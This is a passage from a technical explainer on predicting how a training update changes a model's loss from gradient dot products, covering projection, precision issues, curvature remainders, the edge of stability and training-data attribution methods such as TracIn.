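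Adam's scaling complicates the computation because a rescaled outer product is usually no longer an outer product. Wang and colleagues use the SGD score as a proxy. If the scaling factors are frozen, one can instead compute the exact score by building the probe's full gradient once, multiplying it by P to get a matrix M, and computing Σₜ gₜᵀMaₜ for each training example. This still avoids building the training gradients.

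### Random projection

Random projection replaces each gradient with a much shorter vector. The program multiplies every gradient by the same matrix, which has k rows of random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/k. The dot product of two shortened vectors equals the original dot product on average over random choices of the matrix. With k = 8,192, a gradient of the 7-billion-parameter model shrinks from 28 GB to 33 KB, and all 11,000 gradients take up 360 MB.

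With any one projection matrix, the estimated cosine between two gradients whose true cosine is near zero has a standard error of about 1/√k, where k is the number of dimensions after projection. That is 0.011 at 8,192 dimensions, and halving it takes four times as many dimensions. An error of this size hardly matters if the true cosine is 0.3, but if the true cosine is 0.005, the estimate has the wrong sign about one time in three. Among 10,000 candidates unrelated to the probe, the highest estimated cosine would be around 0.04 by chance.

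*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) measures how much projection changes the rankings in TRAK, an attribution method built on projected gradients. The top-ranked positive example was an exact match in 68% of cases with 1,350 dimensions, 44% with 900 and 26% with 450. TRAK's other approximations preserved much more of the ranking. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) projected the gradients of a 1.2-billion-parameter model down to 1% of their length and reproduced the full-gradient cosines almost perfectly on paraphrased texts. Those projected gradients still had 12 million dimensions, which brings the standard error down to about 0.0003.

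The projection itself can require a lot of memory and computing time. A dense matrix that shortens 7 billion numbers to 8,192 has 57 trillion entries, so programs generate it in pieces or project each layer separately. Hinterleitner and colleagues needed about 158 GPU-hours for a 1% projection of fewer than 1,000 texts and their paraphrases, and did not store the gradients for reuse.

Projecting a and g separately before multiplying them takes less computation. If each is reduced to 64 numbers, each layer's gradient becomes a 64 × 64 table. A 7-billion-parameter model with 196 such layers then needs 3.2 MB per example, or 35 GB for all 11,000 examples. *LoRIF* (2026) compresses each table into a product of thin matrices, which takes as few as 128 numbers per layer instead of 4,096. Separate projections add more noise than a single projection to 4,096 numbers. If two single-token inputs to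 a layer have a cosine of 0.5 and their output gradients are unrelated, the standard error for that layer is about 0.064, compared with 0.016 for the single projection. Summing over many layers averages out some of this noise.

Researchers often justify random projection with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that the projection approximately preserves distances between vectors in a fixed set. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this guarantee is not enough for influence functions, which put the inverse of a curvature matrix between the two gradients. Without regularization, the projection must have at least as many dimensions as the rank of that matrix, which is often close to the number of training examples. Regularizing the matrix by adding a small constant to its diagonal before inverting it can greatly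 reduce the number of dimensions needed.

The program must apply Adam's scaling before projecting the gradient, because projection mixes the parameters together. Alternatively, it can keep a random subset of the gradient's entries and rescale them later, since each entry still belongs to a known parameter. But the subset may miss the few entries that contribute most to the dot product.

### Using only some of the parameters

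A dot product is a sum over parameters, so leaving out layers drops their terms. The partial sum is the correct first-order prediction for an update that changes only the remaining layers. If the real update also changed the omitted layers, their missing terms could be large enough to flip the sign of the prediction.

Frozen parameters don't change, so leaving them out of the dot product loses nothing. *Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2023) trains only a soft prompt, a short sequence of adjustable vectors placed before the input. The gradients have between 768 and 8,192 entries, even for a 62-billion-parameter model, so the method can compare thousands of examples without projection. Likewise, for a model trained with LoRA, the adapter gradients are enough. But adding new LoRA adapters to a fully fine-tuned model just to shorten its gradients amounts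 to randomly projecting each layer's inputs, to only 16 dimensions at rank 16.

Hinterleitner and colleagues tested whether the gradient for a few layers could replace the full gradient. They paraphrased 988 training examples and checked whether each paraphrase's gradient had a higher cosine similarity with the original's gradient than with those of four similar texts. It did 99.3% of the time with the full gradient and 99.8% with a selection of weight matrices containing less than 5% of the parameters. In a harder test, the model wrote a new answer to each paraphrased prompt. The success rate was then 21.8% with the full gradient, barely above the 20% expected by chance, and about 36% with the best selection.

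They chose the matrices by accuracy on this same retrieval task, which gave the selection an advantage. Better retrieval also doesn't guarantee better loss prediction. Removing layers whose gradients don't help recognize a paraphrase can improve retrieval but make the predicted change in loss less accurate, because the parameters in those layers still change during training. Random projection reproduced the full gradient's cosines better, as it is designed to do.

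### What to differentiate and how to scale it

The formula works for any differentiable number the network produces, and the result depends on which number is used. Besides the loss, common choices are the logit (an answer's raw score before the network converts scores to probabilities) and the margin (the correct answer's logit minus a competitor's). A change in a single logit can be misleading, because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

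The margin is often the better quantity to predict when the model is already confident in its answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.99, so the loss is 0.01 and the margin is 4.6. If an update lowers the margin by 5, the model switches to the wrong answer and the loss rises by 0.91. A first-order prediction of the loss gives a rise of only 0.05, because the slope of the loss at the start is −0.01 per unit of margin. Predicting the margin first and then converting it to a loss avoids this error, though the margin may also respond nonlinearly to the parameters.

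The loss on a text may be a sum or a mean over its tokens. Suppose a 10-token example has a dot product of 3 with the probe when both use mean losses, and a 500-token example has a dot product of 1. Using the sum for the training examples changes these to 30 and 500, which reverses the ranking. The right choice for the training examples is whichever the training run used. Many runs average over all the tokens in a batch, which gives long examples more weight.

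Raw dot products also favour examples with long gradients. A candidate with a cosine of 0.05 outranks one with a cosine of 0.5 if the first candidate's gradient is 20 times as long. This ranking is correct under SGD, since the first candidate would change the probe's loss more. But a few examples with unusually long gradients can then appear at the top of the list for almost every probe. *Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery* uses cosines for this reason, although in its comparison on one small model, the choice made little difference to how well the method repaired mislabelled data.

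The difference can be larger when the whole ranking matters. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared methods including raw, unit-length and Adam-adjusted gradients on 35 models fine-tuned with LoRA. The gradient methods largely agreed on which texts resemble each other, but their full rankings agreed only moderately.

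### Numerical precision

People usually run large models in bf16, a 16-bit format with a rounding error of up to 0.4% per number. Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, compared LoRA gradients computed in bf16 and in 32-bit arithmetic (fp32) for Gemma-4-12B. On prompts of 2,400 to 3,600 tokens containing medical scans, the two agreed in the upper half of the network, with cosines of at least 0.98. In the lowest third they were nearly at right angles, with median cosines of 0.02 and 0.01 in its two blocks of layers. Long prompts had the same effect even when they contained only text, with the median cosine in the lowest 12 layers falling from about 0.7 for short prompts to −0.13 at around 2,260 tokens. Qwen3.8-27B was much less affected, with cosines of 0.67 to 0.93 on the prompts with scans.

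The errors came from the forward pass. When Lee ran the backward pass in fp32 on intermediate values from a bf16 forward pass, the result matched the bf16 gradient. Converting finished gradients to fp32 before taking dot products therefore doesn't help. The unreliable layers can also dominate the dot product, since gradients passing through the unstable part of the network made the overall gradient roughly ten times longer during training.

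Lee considers the fp32 gradient a valid reference because random changes of one part in a million to the network's intermediate values left it almost unchanged. Changes of one part in 10,000 lowered its cosine with the original gradient below 0.9 in seven of ten measurements. A gradient this sensitive may also change quickly as the parameters move, in which case even an accurate gradient could give a poor prediction. Lee's remedy, which blocks part of the backward pass, improved training on one task. However, the altered gradient had a cosine of 0.01 to 0.35 with the fp32 gradient, so it is unsuitable for predicting the loss.

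These measurements cover a handful of prompts per condition, so they do not show how common the problem is. A quick way to check for it is to compute the gradients of a few probes in both formats and compare them layer by layer.

### Current software

*dattri-LLM* (September 2026) combines most of these methods in one library. The user wraps an existing training call in a short block of code, without changing the training loop. The library attaches hooks, small functions that run whenever data passes through a layer, to record *a* on the forward pass and *g* on the backward pass. It can also apply Adam's scaling at that point and save the results for later queries.

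For each layer and operation, the library estimates whether the ghost method or full gradients would take less arithmetic, and uses that method. Both give the same answer apart from rounding. Projecting a and g down to 64 numbers each lowers the storage threshold from 2,048 tokens to 32, so for most texts the 64 × 64 table takes less space to store than a and g.

With this projection, four H200 GPUs computed gradient dot products for 613 texts per second on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and 6.9 per second on one with 110 billion. Each text was 512 tokens long. At the slower rate, 10,000 candidate texts would take about 24 minutes. Averaged over several attribution methods and settings, the library was 3.2 times as fast as its fastest competitor.

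The speed tests used bf16 and left out the embedding and output layers. In separate accuracy tests, the library's developers trained and evaluated the models in fp32 because the changes in loss they needed to measure were very small.

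## Checking the prediction for a single step

The gradient changes as the parameters move, so even with the right update and an accurate gradient, the first-order prediction leaves a remainder.

### How large the remainder is

Imagine moving the parameters along the straight line from θ to θ + Δ, with s rising from 0 to 1. At each point, the probe's loss is changing at the rate ∇L(θ + sΔ) · Δ. The first-order formula uses the rate at the start for the whole step. But the rate itself changes, and how fast it changes depends on the curvature matrix H, the matrix of second derivatives of the probe's loss. If H is constant along the line, the rate at point s is ∇L(θ) · Δ + sΔᵀHΔ. Averaging over s from 0 to 1 turns the second term into half of ΔᵀHΔ, so

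remainder = ½ΔᵀHΔ + higher-order terms

Here ΔᵀHΔ is the dot product of the update Δ with HΔ. The higher-order terms come from changes in H along the step, and they shrink at least as fast as the cube of the step length.

In the logistic regression example, ΔᵀHΔ equals ŷ(1 − ŷ) times the squared change in the probe's score. At a learning rate of 0.1 the score changes by 0.151, so the second-order term is ½ × 0.235 × 0.151² = 0.00268, compared with a true remainder of 0.00271.

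There is also a bound that does not need H in full. Suppose that along the step the gradient never changes by more than K times the distance moved. Then

|remainder| ≤ (K/2)‖Δ‖²

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* gives a short proof of the bound by integrating the change in the gradient along the step. The bound holds for any optimizer if Δ is the actual update.

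In the worked example, K is 1.25 and the update has length 0.0844, so the bound on the remainder is 0.0045. The true remainder is 0.0027. The bound is usually much looser for a large network, because K reflects the most sharply curved direction and the update may move very little in that direction. A network with ReLU units may have no finite K on a step that crosses a kink, since the gradient can jump there.

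An inaccurate gradient adds a second source of error. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, a method for keeping language models safe during fine-tuning, bound the total error by ε‖Δ‖ + (K/2)‖Δ‖², where ε is the length of the error in the gradient. The first term shrinks in proportion to the step, as does the predicted change, so a smaller step does not reduce the relative error caused by an inaccurate gradient.

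### Why the sign fails near a right angle

The predicted change in loss is ‖∇L‖‖Δ‖ times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the update. The remainder, which is the actual change minus the predicted change, depends instead on the curvature along the update, which can be large at any angle. When the cosine is close to zero, the remainder can therefore be larger than the prediction.

The prediction is certain to have the right sign if its size exceeds the bound on the remainder. Dividing both by ‖∇L‖‖Δ‖ gives

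|cosine| > K‖Δ‖ / (2‖∇L‖)

In the worked example, the predicted sign is reliable if the cosine between the update and the gradient exceeds 0.038 in magnitude, and the cosine is −0.8. The prediction can have the wrong sign when the cosine is closer to zero. Suppose a probe has loss 1 + a + 2b², where a and b are the model's two parameters, both starting at zero. The gradient is (1, 0), and the update (−0.001, 0.1) has a cosine of −0.01 with it. The predicted change is −0.001, but the actual change is −0.001 + 2 × 0.1² = +0.019. Halving the update still gives the wrong sign, with a predicted change of −0.0005 and an actual change of +0.0045. The predicted sign is correct only when the update is less than a twentieth of its original length.

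This failure cannot occur in logistic regression, because the loss depends on the weights only through the score. An update at a right angle to the gradient does not change the score, so the predicted and actual changes in the third row of the earlier table were both exactly zero. The loss of a deep network, however, curves in many directions besides that of its gradient.

Cosines near zero are common because most training examples have little to do with any given probe. A very short gradient causes the same problem. At a minimum of the probe's loss, the gradient is zero, so the predicted change is zero for every update, but any update that changes the loss will raise it.

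### The worked example at larger steps

The following table repeats the step on the input (2, 1) at four learning rates. The third column adds the second-order term to the prediction.

| Learning rate | Predicted change | With second-order term | Actual change | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.0470 | −0.0463 | −0.0463 | +0.0007 |
| 0.1 | −0.0940 | −0.0913 | −0.0913 | +0.0027 |
| 1 | −0.940 | −0.672 | −0.664 | +0.276 |
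| 10 | −9.40 | +17.40 | −0.974 | +8.43 |

At a learning rate of 1, the first-order prediction is about 40% too large, and adding the second-order term removes nearly all of the error. At a learning rate of 10, the first-order prediction is a drop of 9.40, which is impossible because the probe's loss is only 0.974 and cannot fall below zero. Adding the second-order term here makes the error larger and wrongly predicts that the loss will rise. This happens because the second-order formula is a parabola, which climbs again after its lowest point, while the real loss flattens out once the model is confident of the right answer. The second-order term therefore helps only when the step is short enough that the curvature at the start still describes the loss along the rest of the step.

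### Measurements on language models

Chang and colleagues tested how far the parameters of a language model can move before the approximation becomes inaccurate. For each of 100 factual statements, they computed the gradient of the correct answer's logit with respect to the parameters of layer 10 of Qwen3-4B. They moved those parameters a fixed distance along the gradient and measured how much the logit rose. They then fitted a line to the actual changes against the predicted ones. If the predictions were perfect, the slope and the R² (the share of the variation between facts that the line explains) would both be 1.

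| Distance moved | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | above 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

At a distance of 0.01, the formula ranks the facts almost perfectly but overestimates the differences between them. At 0.1, it is nearly useless even for ranking. The conditions were favourable because each update pointed along the gradient of the quantity being predicted, so the cosine between them was 1. The experiment also used logits, which do not flatten out as a loss does when the model becomes confident. For this layer of this model, the formula stops ranking well somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, and other layers and directions will have their own thresholds.

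Wang and colleagues measured the relative error of first- and second-order predictions of the change in validation loss on GPT-2. They drew 20 random subsets of a training batch, computed the change from a step on each subset alone, and compared it with the predictions.

| Learning rate | First-order error | Second-order error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | generally below 5% | generally below 2% |
| 0.0001 | generally below 10% | generally below 4% |

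The error is larger at the smaller learning rate, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to numerical error, because at a learning rate of 0.0001 the change in loss is so small that rounding error is a noticeable part of it. They also discarded the most extreme 20% of the errors, to exclude steps that left the loss almost unchanged. Excluding those steps is reasonable when computing an average, but the first-order prediction is least reliable on them.

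Their formula also assumes plain SGD steps, which are much shorter than Adam's. If a step moved each of this model's 124 million parameters by 0.0006, the peak learning rate of their AdamW pretraining runs, it would have length 0.0006 × √124,000,000, or about 6.7. An SGD step at a learning rate of 0.001 would need a gradient of length 6,700 to go as far. Most Adam steps are shorter than 6.7, and the curvature along them may be lower, but a 5% error for SGD steps is weak evidence of how large the error would be for Adam. The one-step tests by Ding and colleagues and by Ruscio and colleagues are better evidence for Adam.

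*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* tested the prediction on two methods of training on preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, was tested on Qwen3-1.7B. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that uses scores from a reward model, was tested on Pythia-2.8B. The probes were the finished model's answers to a set of prompts about helpfulness. At each of several checkpoints, the researchers computed the dot product of the probes' average gradient and the training gradient, then applied one gradient step to a copy of the model and measured the change in the probes' loss. Across checkpoints, the squared correlation between the dot product and the change in loss was about 1.

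The result supports using the dot product to follow how the effect of training changes over a run, as the paper does. It is a weaker test of how large the predicted changes are, because the score omits the learning rate and doubling every prediction would not change the correlation. Averaging over many answers also hides errors on individual ones.

Qi and colleagues tested predictions of behaviour instead of loss. They predicted changes in a safety score, the average probability that a judge model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, assigns to a response being safe. They estimated the score's gradient from 50 harmful prompts, altered the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and measured the score on 100 other prompts. They altered the weights by adding and subtracting their method's safety update and random combinations of its components. They repeated the test with alterations of four sizes, where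 size 1 is the one the method uses, and used GPT-4o as a second judge.

| Size of update | Correlation, Llama Guard | Same sign, Llama Guard | Correlation, GPT-4o | Same sign, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 97.4% | 0.90 | 94.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 96.2% | 0.88 | 92.8% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 94.3% | 0.84 | 90.6% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 85.7% | 0.68 | 80.9% |

Random guessing would get the sign right about half the time. Curvature would explain the drop between sizes 1 and 2. The errors at size 0.25 probably have other causes, such as estimating the gradient from only 50 prompts, or the approximation needed to differentiate a score for generated text. GPT-4o is the more independent test because Qi and colleagues obtained the gradient by differentiating through Llama Guard. All the alterations used components where the estimated gradient was strong, so the results do not show how well the method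 would predict the effect of an unrelated update.

### The edge of stability

For the training loss, there is a reason to expect large remainders at the learning rates people use. Take one step of gradient descent on the whole training set, so that Δ = −ηg, where g is the gradient of the average training loss. Let λ be the curvature along the gradient, gᵀHg/‖g‖². The first two terms of the change in loss are

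−η‖g‖² + ½η²λ‖g‖² = −η‖g‖²(1 − ηλ/2)

The first-order term always predicts a decrease. When the curvature λ equals 2/η, where η is the learning rate, the second-order term cancels that decrease exactly. For example, the loss 100x² has a curvature of 200 everywhere. At x = 1 its gradient is also 200, so a step at a learning rate of 0.01 moves x to −1, where the loss is 100 again. The predicted change is −400, but the actual change is 0. With higher curvature at the same learning rate, each step would overshoot the minimum by more than the last.

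Bu and Xu (2024), in *Gradient Descent with Generalized Newton's Method*, choose the learning rate that minimizes the second-order formula for the loss along the optimizer's direction. For gradient descent, this rate is 1/λ, where λ is the curvature of the loss along the gradient. By this formula, the first-order prediction is twice the actual decrease in loss even at this rate, which is the best one for a single step.

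Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that training drives networks towards the cancellation point. They trained many small networks by full-batch gradient descent and tracked the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the training loss in any direction. The sharpness tended to rise until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value. After that, the loss rose on some steps but kept falling over longer periods.

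Learning rates low enough to avoid this regime can be impractical. In one image classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228. Training while staying below the threshold would have taken at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a learning rate of 0.16.

The second-order formula fails here too. If the loss were quadratic, the parameters would swing back and forth along the sharpest direction in ever larger steps and training would diverge. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) summarizes and extends the self-stabilization theory, which holds that third-order effects prevent this. As the swings grow, they slowly push the parameters towards regions of lower sharpness, which makes the swings smaller again. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026)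 finds that sharpness rises only if the level at which it would settle is above its starting level and the learning rate allows it to rise.

A first-order prediction for a single probe can still be accurate. Sharpness is the curvature in the most curved direction, but a step usually has components in many other directions, where the first-order term may be accurate. Sharpness also describes the average training loss, while the remainder for a probe depends on the curvature of the probe's own loss along the update. In the one-parameter example, a probe with loss 200 + 10x has no curvature. Its loss drops by 20 on the first step and rises by 20 on the next, and the first-order formula predicts both changes exactly.

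Kwag and colleagues show that the edge affects examples unevenly. They trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and, when it reached the edge, split the run in two. One branch kept the learning rate and the other halved it, which took the second branch off the edge for a time. Loss on unusual or mislabelled images fell faster at the edge, while loss on typical images and those near the class boundary fell faster away from it. When training reached the edge, the gradients of the unusual images lay almost entirely along the sharpest direction. In natural images the link was weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between an image's distance from its class average and its alignment with that direction. The trade-off also weakened with more classes. Still, it suggests that first-order predictions may be less reliable for unusual probes than for typical ones, though nobody seems to have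 tested this directly.

#### Language model pretraining

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for the edge of stability at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters. Most runs used AdamW, for which the relevant curvature is the curvature after Adam's rescaling. Random batches also shift the stability threshold away from 2/η. They therefore replaced the loss at each checkpoint with its second-order approximation and simulated further training on this approximation, at learning rates above and below the real one. At many checkpoints the simulation diverged at learning rates only slightly above the real one. In one illustrated case it stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real rate and diverged at 1.2 times.

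The pattern was common but not universal. Models left the edge when the learning rate fell towards the end of training, and after a large enough drop they did not return before the run ended. With small batches, the simulations stayed bounded after early training at every learning rate tested. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate may therefore take place well away from the edge, though these experiments did not include any such fine-tuning.

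In every case examined, the loss also had negative curvature, meaning that it curves downwards in some directions. This causes a separate failure, because the second-order approximation then has no minimum and diverges at any learning rate. After the initial warm-up, the negative curvature was less than a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature. Its effect on one step may be small, but when an update mostly follows these directions, the loss ends up lower than the first-order prediction.

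The simulations ran for many steps, so a divergence does not measure the error of a single step. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, measured single steps more directly. Muon is an optimizer that replaces each weight matrix's gradient with an update of about equal size in every direction the gradient contains. They studied a version without momentum, in models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters, and split the expected change in the overall loss exactly into a first-order descent term and a remainder.

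At a constant learning rate and under mild conditions, the remainder provably cannot stay smaller than the first-order descent by a fixed margin indefinitely. If it did, every step would lower the loss by at least some fixed amount, and the loss would eventually fall below its minimum. Noise from small batches brings the two terms closer to equal, because it makes the update point less accurately down the slope of the overall loss without making it shorter. In the runs with 130 million parameters, the two terms nearly cancelled before the sharpness measure reached 2/η. A forecast of the average loss from the gradient alone would then show a steady decrease, even though the steps barely lower the loss on average.

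Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Kalra and colleagues that reports edge-like behaviour under AdamW in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

### Integrating along the step

If the gradient changes too much during a step, one remedy is to recompute it on the way. Adding up the rate of change over the whole line from θ to θ + Δ gives the actual change with no remainder:

actual change = ∫₀¹ ∇L(θ + sΔ) · Δ ds

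The first-order formula is the crudest estimate of this integral, because it uses only the rate at s = 0. The worked example at a learning rate of 1, where the actual change is −0.6635, shows how quickly a few more points help:

| Where the gradient is computed | Estimated change | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Start only | −0.9400 | 0.2765 |
| Midpoint only | −0.6593 | 0.0042 |
| Average of start and end | −0.6716 | 0.0080 |
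| Start, midpoint and end, weighted 1 : 4 : 1 | −0.6634 | 0.0001 |

The midpoint formula uses no more gradients than the original formula, and its error is about 65 times smaller. Over a moderate step, the loss's rate of change is almost linear, so its value at the midpoint is close to its average. At a learning rate of 10, the rate is far from linear because nearly all the improvement happens in the first fifth of the step. The actual change in loss is −0.974, but the midpoint formula gives −0.01 and the three-point rule gives −1.58. Eleven evenly spaced points, with the corresponding weights, give −0.967.

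One forward pass measures the total change with less compute, but integration gives a dot product with Δ, which can be divided among parameters or training examples. Loss Change Allocation uses integration this way. The endpoint gradients need no extra computation if the probe's gradient is already computed at every checkpoint.

The method requires the finished update, so using it for screening takes a lot of compute. Screening ten thousand candidate examples would mean recomputing the probe's gradient at ten thousand different midpoints. The method also corrects only the error from curvature. If the gradients are inaccurate, as in the bf16 measurements by Lee, averaging several of them may not help.

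### A test procedure

A small test is worth running before relying on first-order predictions for a particular model. It should use the same updates and probes as the application. The steps are to save the parameters, compute the predicted change for a few hundred probes, apply the real update, and measure the actual changes. The sample should include probes with predictions near zero, since leaving them out will make the method look better than it is.

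The check should use the same tokens and loss definition throughout, with dropout and other sources of randomness turned off. It also needs enough numerical precision to measure the remainder. Near a loss of 0.974, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so a loss stored in bf16 would be too coarse to show the remainder of 0.0027 in the worked example.

When actual changes are plotted against predicted changes, the fitted line should have a slope close to 1 and pass close to the origin. A high correlation with the wrong slope often comes from a mistake in scale, such as using a sum over tokens where training used a mean, or forgetting to divide by the batch size. If the slope falls below 1 only for large updates, as it did for Chang and colleagues, curvature is the more likely cause.

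The next check is how often the predicted and actual loss changes have the same sign, counted separately for large and small predictions. The overall percentage can mislead, because if an update improves 90% of the probes, always predicting an improvement would score 90%. Predictions can be ignored when the cosine between the probe's gradient and the update is so close to zero that agreement is near chance.

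Finally, multiply the same update by one half and repeat the measurement. (Training again at half the learning rate with a new batch would change the direction too.) The predicted change halves, but a remainder due to curvature should fall to a quarter. In the worked example it goes from 0.0027 to 0.0007. Other results point to other problems:

| Effect of halving the update | Likely cause |
|---|---|
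| Remainder falls to about a quarter | Ordinary curvature |
| Remainder falls to about half, however small the update | Wrong gradient or incomplete update |
| Remainder barely changes or jumps about | Rounding or randomness in the loss |
| Ratio is irregular at first but settles at a quarter for smaller updates | Original step too long for a second-order description |

If someone leaves the second weight out of the dot product in the worked example, the prediction is −0.0470, the actual change is −0.0913, and the apparent remainder is −0.0443. Halving the update reduces the remainder to −0.0228, which is about half rather than the quarter expected with a correct gradient, and this reveals the mistake. Forgetting Adam's momentum would produce the same pattern. At a learning rate of 10 (the last row of the table), halving the update only reduces the remainder from 8.43 to 3.73. The result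 of a single halving there could be mistaken for a sign of a wrong gradient, so it's best to halve several times.

The finite difference between the losses at θ + Δ and θ − Δ provides a gradient-free check on the predicted change. The second-order term is roughly the average of these two losses minus the loss at θ. For the worked example at a learning rate of 0.1, this is +0.0027. Bu and Xu fit a parabola to these three losses to set the learning rate, and use the result only if the fit's R² is above 0.99, the loss slopes downwards along the step, and it curves upwards.

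The test needs repeating at several points in training, because curvature changes as the model learns and as the learning rate falls. A model that passes the test late in pretraining, after the learning rate has decayed, might have failed it a few thousand steps earlier.

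## Extending the prediction to a whole training run

The simplest way to extend the prediction to a whole run is to compute one gradient at the start and use it for the entire change in the parameters. A more careful method recomputes the gradient during the run and adds up the predictions for each short stretch. A third method, unrolling, estimates how a small change to one step would alter all the later steps, so it can estimate what the final loss would have been if training had left out a particular example.

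### One gradient or many

For a run from θ₀ to θ_T, the single-gradient prediction is

predicted change = ∇L(θ₀) · (θ_T − θ₀)

and the summed prediction is

predicted change = Σₜ ∇L(θₜ) · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)

The single-gradient prediction and the sum of one-step predictions both use the probe's gradient. The single-gradient prediction needs one gradient and two checkpoints, but it assumes that the gradient hardly changes over the whole run, while the sum assumes this only within each step. The actual changes in loss over consecutive steps add up to the actual change over the run, so the error of the sum is the total of the one-step remainders.

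When we extend the logistic regression example to ten steps on the input (2, 1) at a learning rate of 0.1, the probe's loss falls from 0.974 to 0.479, an actual change of −0.495.

| When the probe's gradient is computed | Predicted change | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start | −0.614 | 0.119 |
| At the start and after step 5 | −0.557 | 0.063 |
| Before every step | −0.507 | 0.013 |

The error is nearly proportional to the number of steps between gradients. Cutting a path into n equal pieces makes each remainder about n² times smaller, but there are n remainders, so the total falls by a factor of about n. The remainders in this example all have the same sign, so none of them cancel, and in the replays by Ruscio and colleagues they also added up in one direction.

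TracIn divides the summed prediction among the training examples. Under SGD with batches of b examples, the score of a training example z is

TracIn(z) = Σ (η_t/b) ∇L_probe(θ_t) · ∇L_z(θ_t)

where the sum runs over the steps that used z, and a positive score means that z lowered the probe's loss. Pruthi and colleagues derive this from an ideal score that uses the actual change in the probe's loss at each step. If each step uses one example, the ideal scores of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in the probe's loss. There is no obvious way to divide an actual change among the members of a batch, but the first-order formula divides easily. On a network with 240,000 parameters that classifies handwritten digits, the first-order prediction for each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change, over 100 test images.

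Computing these gradients at every step means replaying the whole run, so the practical version of TracIn sums η ∇L_probe · ∇L_z over a few saved checkpoints. This assumes that, between neighbouring checkpoints, training visits each example once and keeps the learning rate constant. It also assumes that the gradients at a checkpoint approximate those at the step that used the example.

Pruthi and colleagues approximated the full sum more closely using checkpoints where the loss was falling quickly than using the same number of evenly spaced checkpoints. A single checkpoint from the middle of the run also did better than the last one, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened. In an image classifier, the 30th checkpoint was better for finding mislabelled deer and frogs, while the 150th was better for finding mislabelled trucks, probably because the model learned these classes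 at different times.

### When one gradient is enough

In some runs the gradients barely change, so one set computed at the start is enough to predict the whole run. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) defines this "kernel behavior" by two conditions. The change in the network's output must be close to its first-order approximation, and the gradient of the output must stay close to its value before training. The empirical neural tangent kernel, which is the table of dot products between output gradients, then stays nearly fixed.

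The conditions concern the gradient of the output, but the gradient of the loss can still change a lot. In logistic regression, the gradient of the score is the input, so it never changes, yet the single-gradient prediction above was 24% too large. The model's error on the probe fell from 0.62 to 0.38 over the ten steps, and the gradient of the loss shrank with it. In the kernel regime, it is therefore better to predict the logits first and then convert them to a loss, as with the margin earlier. This method is exact for logistic regression.

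Theorists first proved that the kernel stays fixed for infinitely wide networks with random starting weights. Malladi and colleagues extended the result to pretrained models by assuming that a suitable prompt makes the new task a special case of what the model already does. A sufficiently wide model then makes almost no errors on the task at the start, so fine-tuning changes it little. Real models have finite width, so researchers have to measure whether they come close to this behavior.

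Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. Eight tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour. One that did not was a question-classification task whose prompt was just a colon, which gave the model little information about what to predict. The fixed kernel performed well on news classification, but ordinary fine-tuning did not always show kernel behaviour on that task, probably because its best learning rate was too large for the approximation.

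The thresholds were lenient and hand-picked. The linearized model only had to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel passed if its entries changed on average by less than twice their original size. Meeting these thresholds is enough to show that a linear account captures much of what fine-tuning does on these tasks, but predicting the loss on one input requires more accuracy.

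Later evidence is mixed. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) measured a kernel computed separately for each token position and found that the kernels before and after fine-tuning had an alignment above 0.95 in every configuration, with a median of 0.980. But the kernel does move early in training, so the paper treats the fixed kernel as a useful design model rather than an exact description. It also notes that small weight changes are only indirect evidence of linearity, since they can still rotate the kernel.

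*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests the linear prediction on published models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. It predicts each tuned model's logits from the gradients at its starting point and the total parameter update, then measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the real and predicted token probabilities, which is zero when the two agree. The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models tuned by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but 12.7 and 17.9 for two models tuned on supervised examples. Guessing uniformly among 150,000 tokens would give a divergence of at most 11.9, so the linear prediction was worse than a uniform guess for both supervised models.

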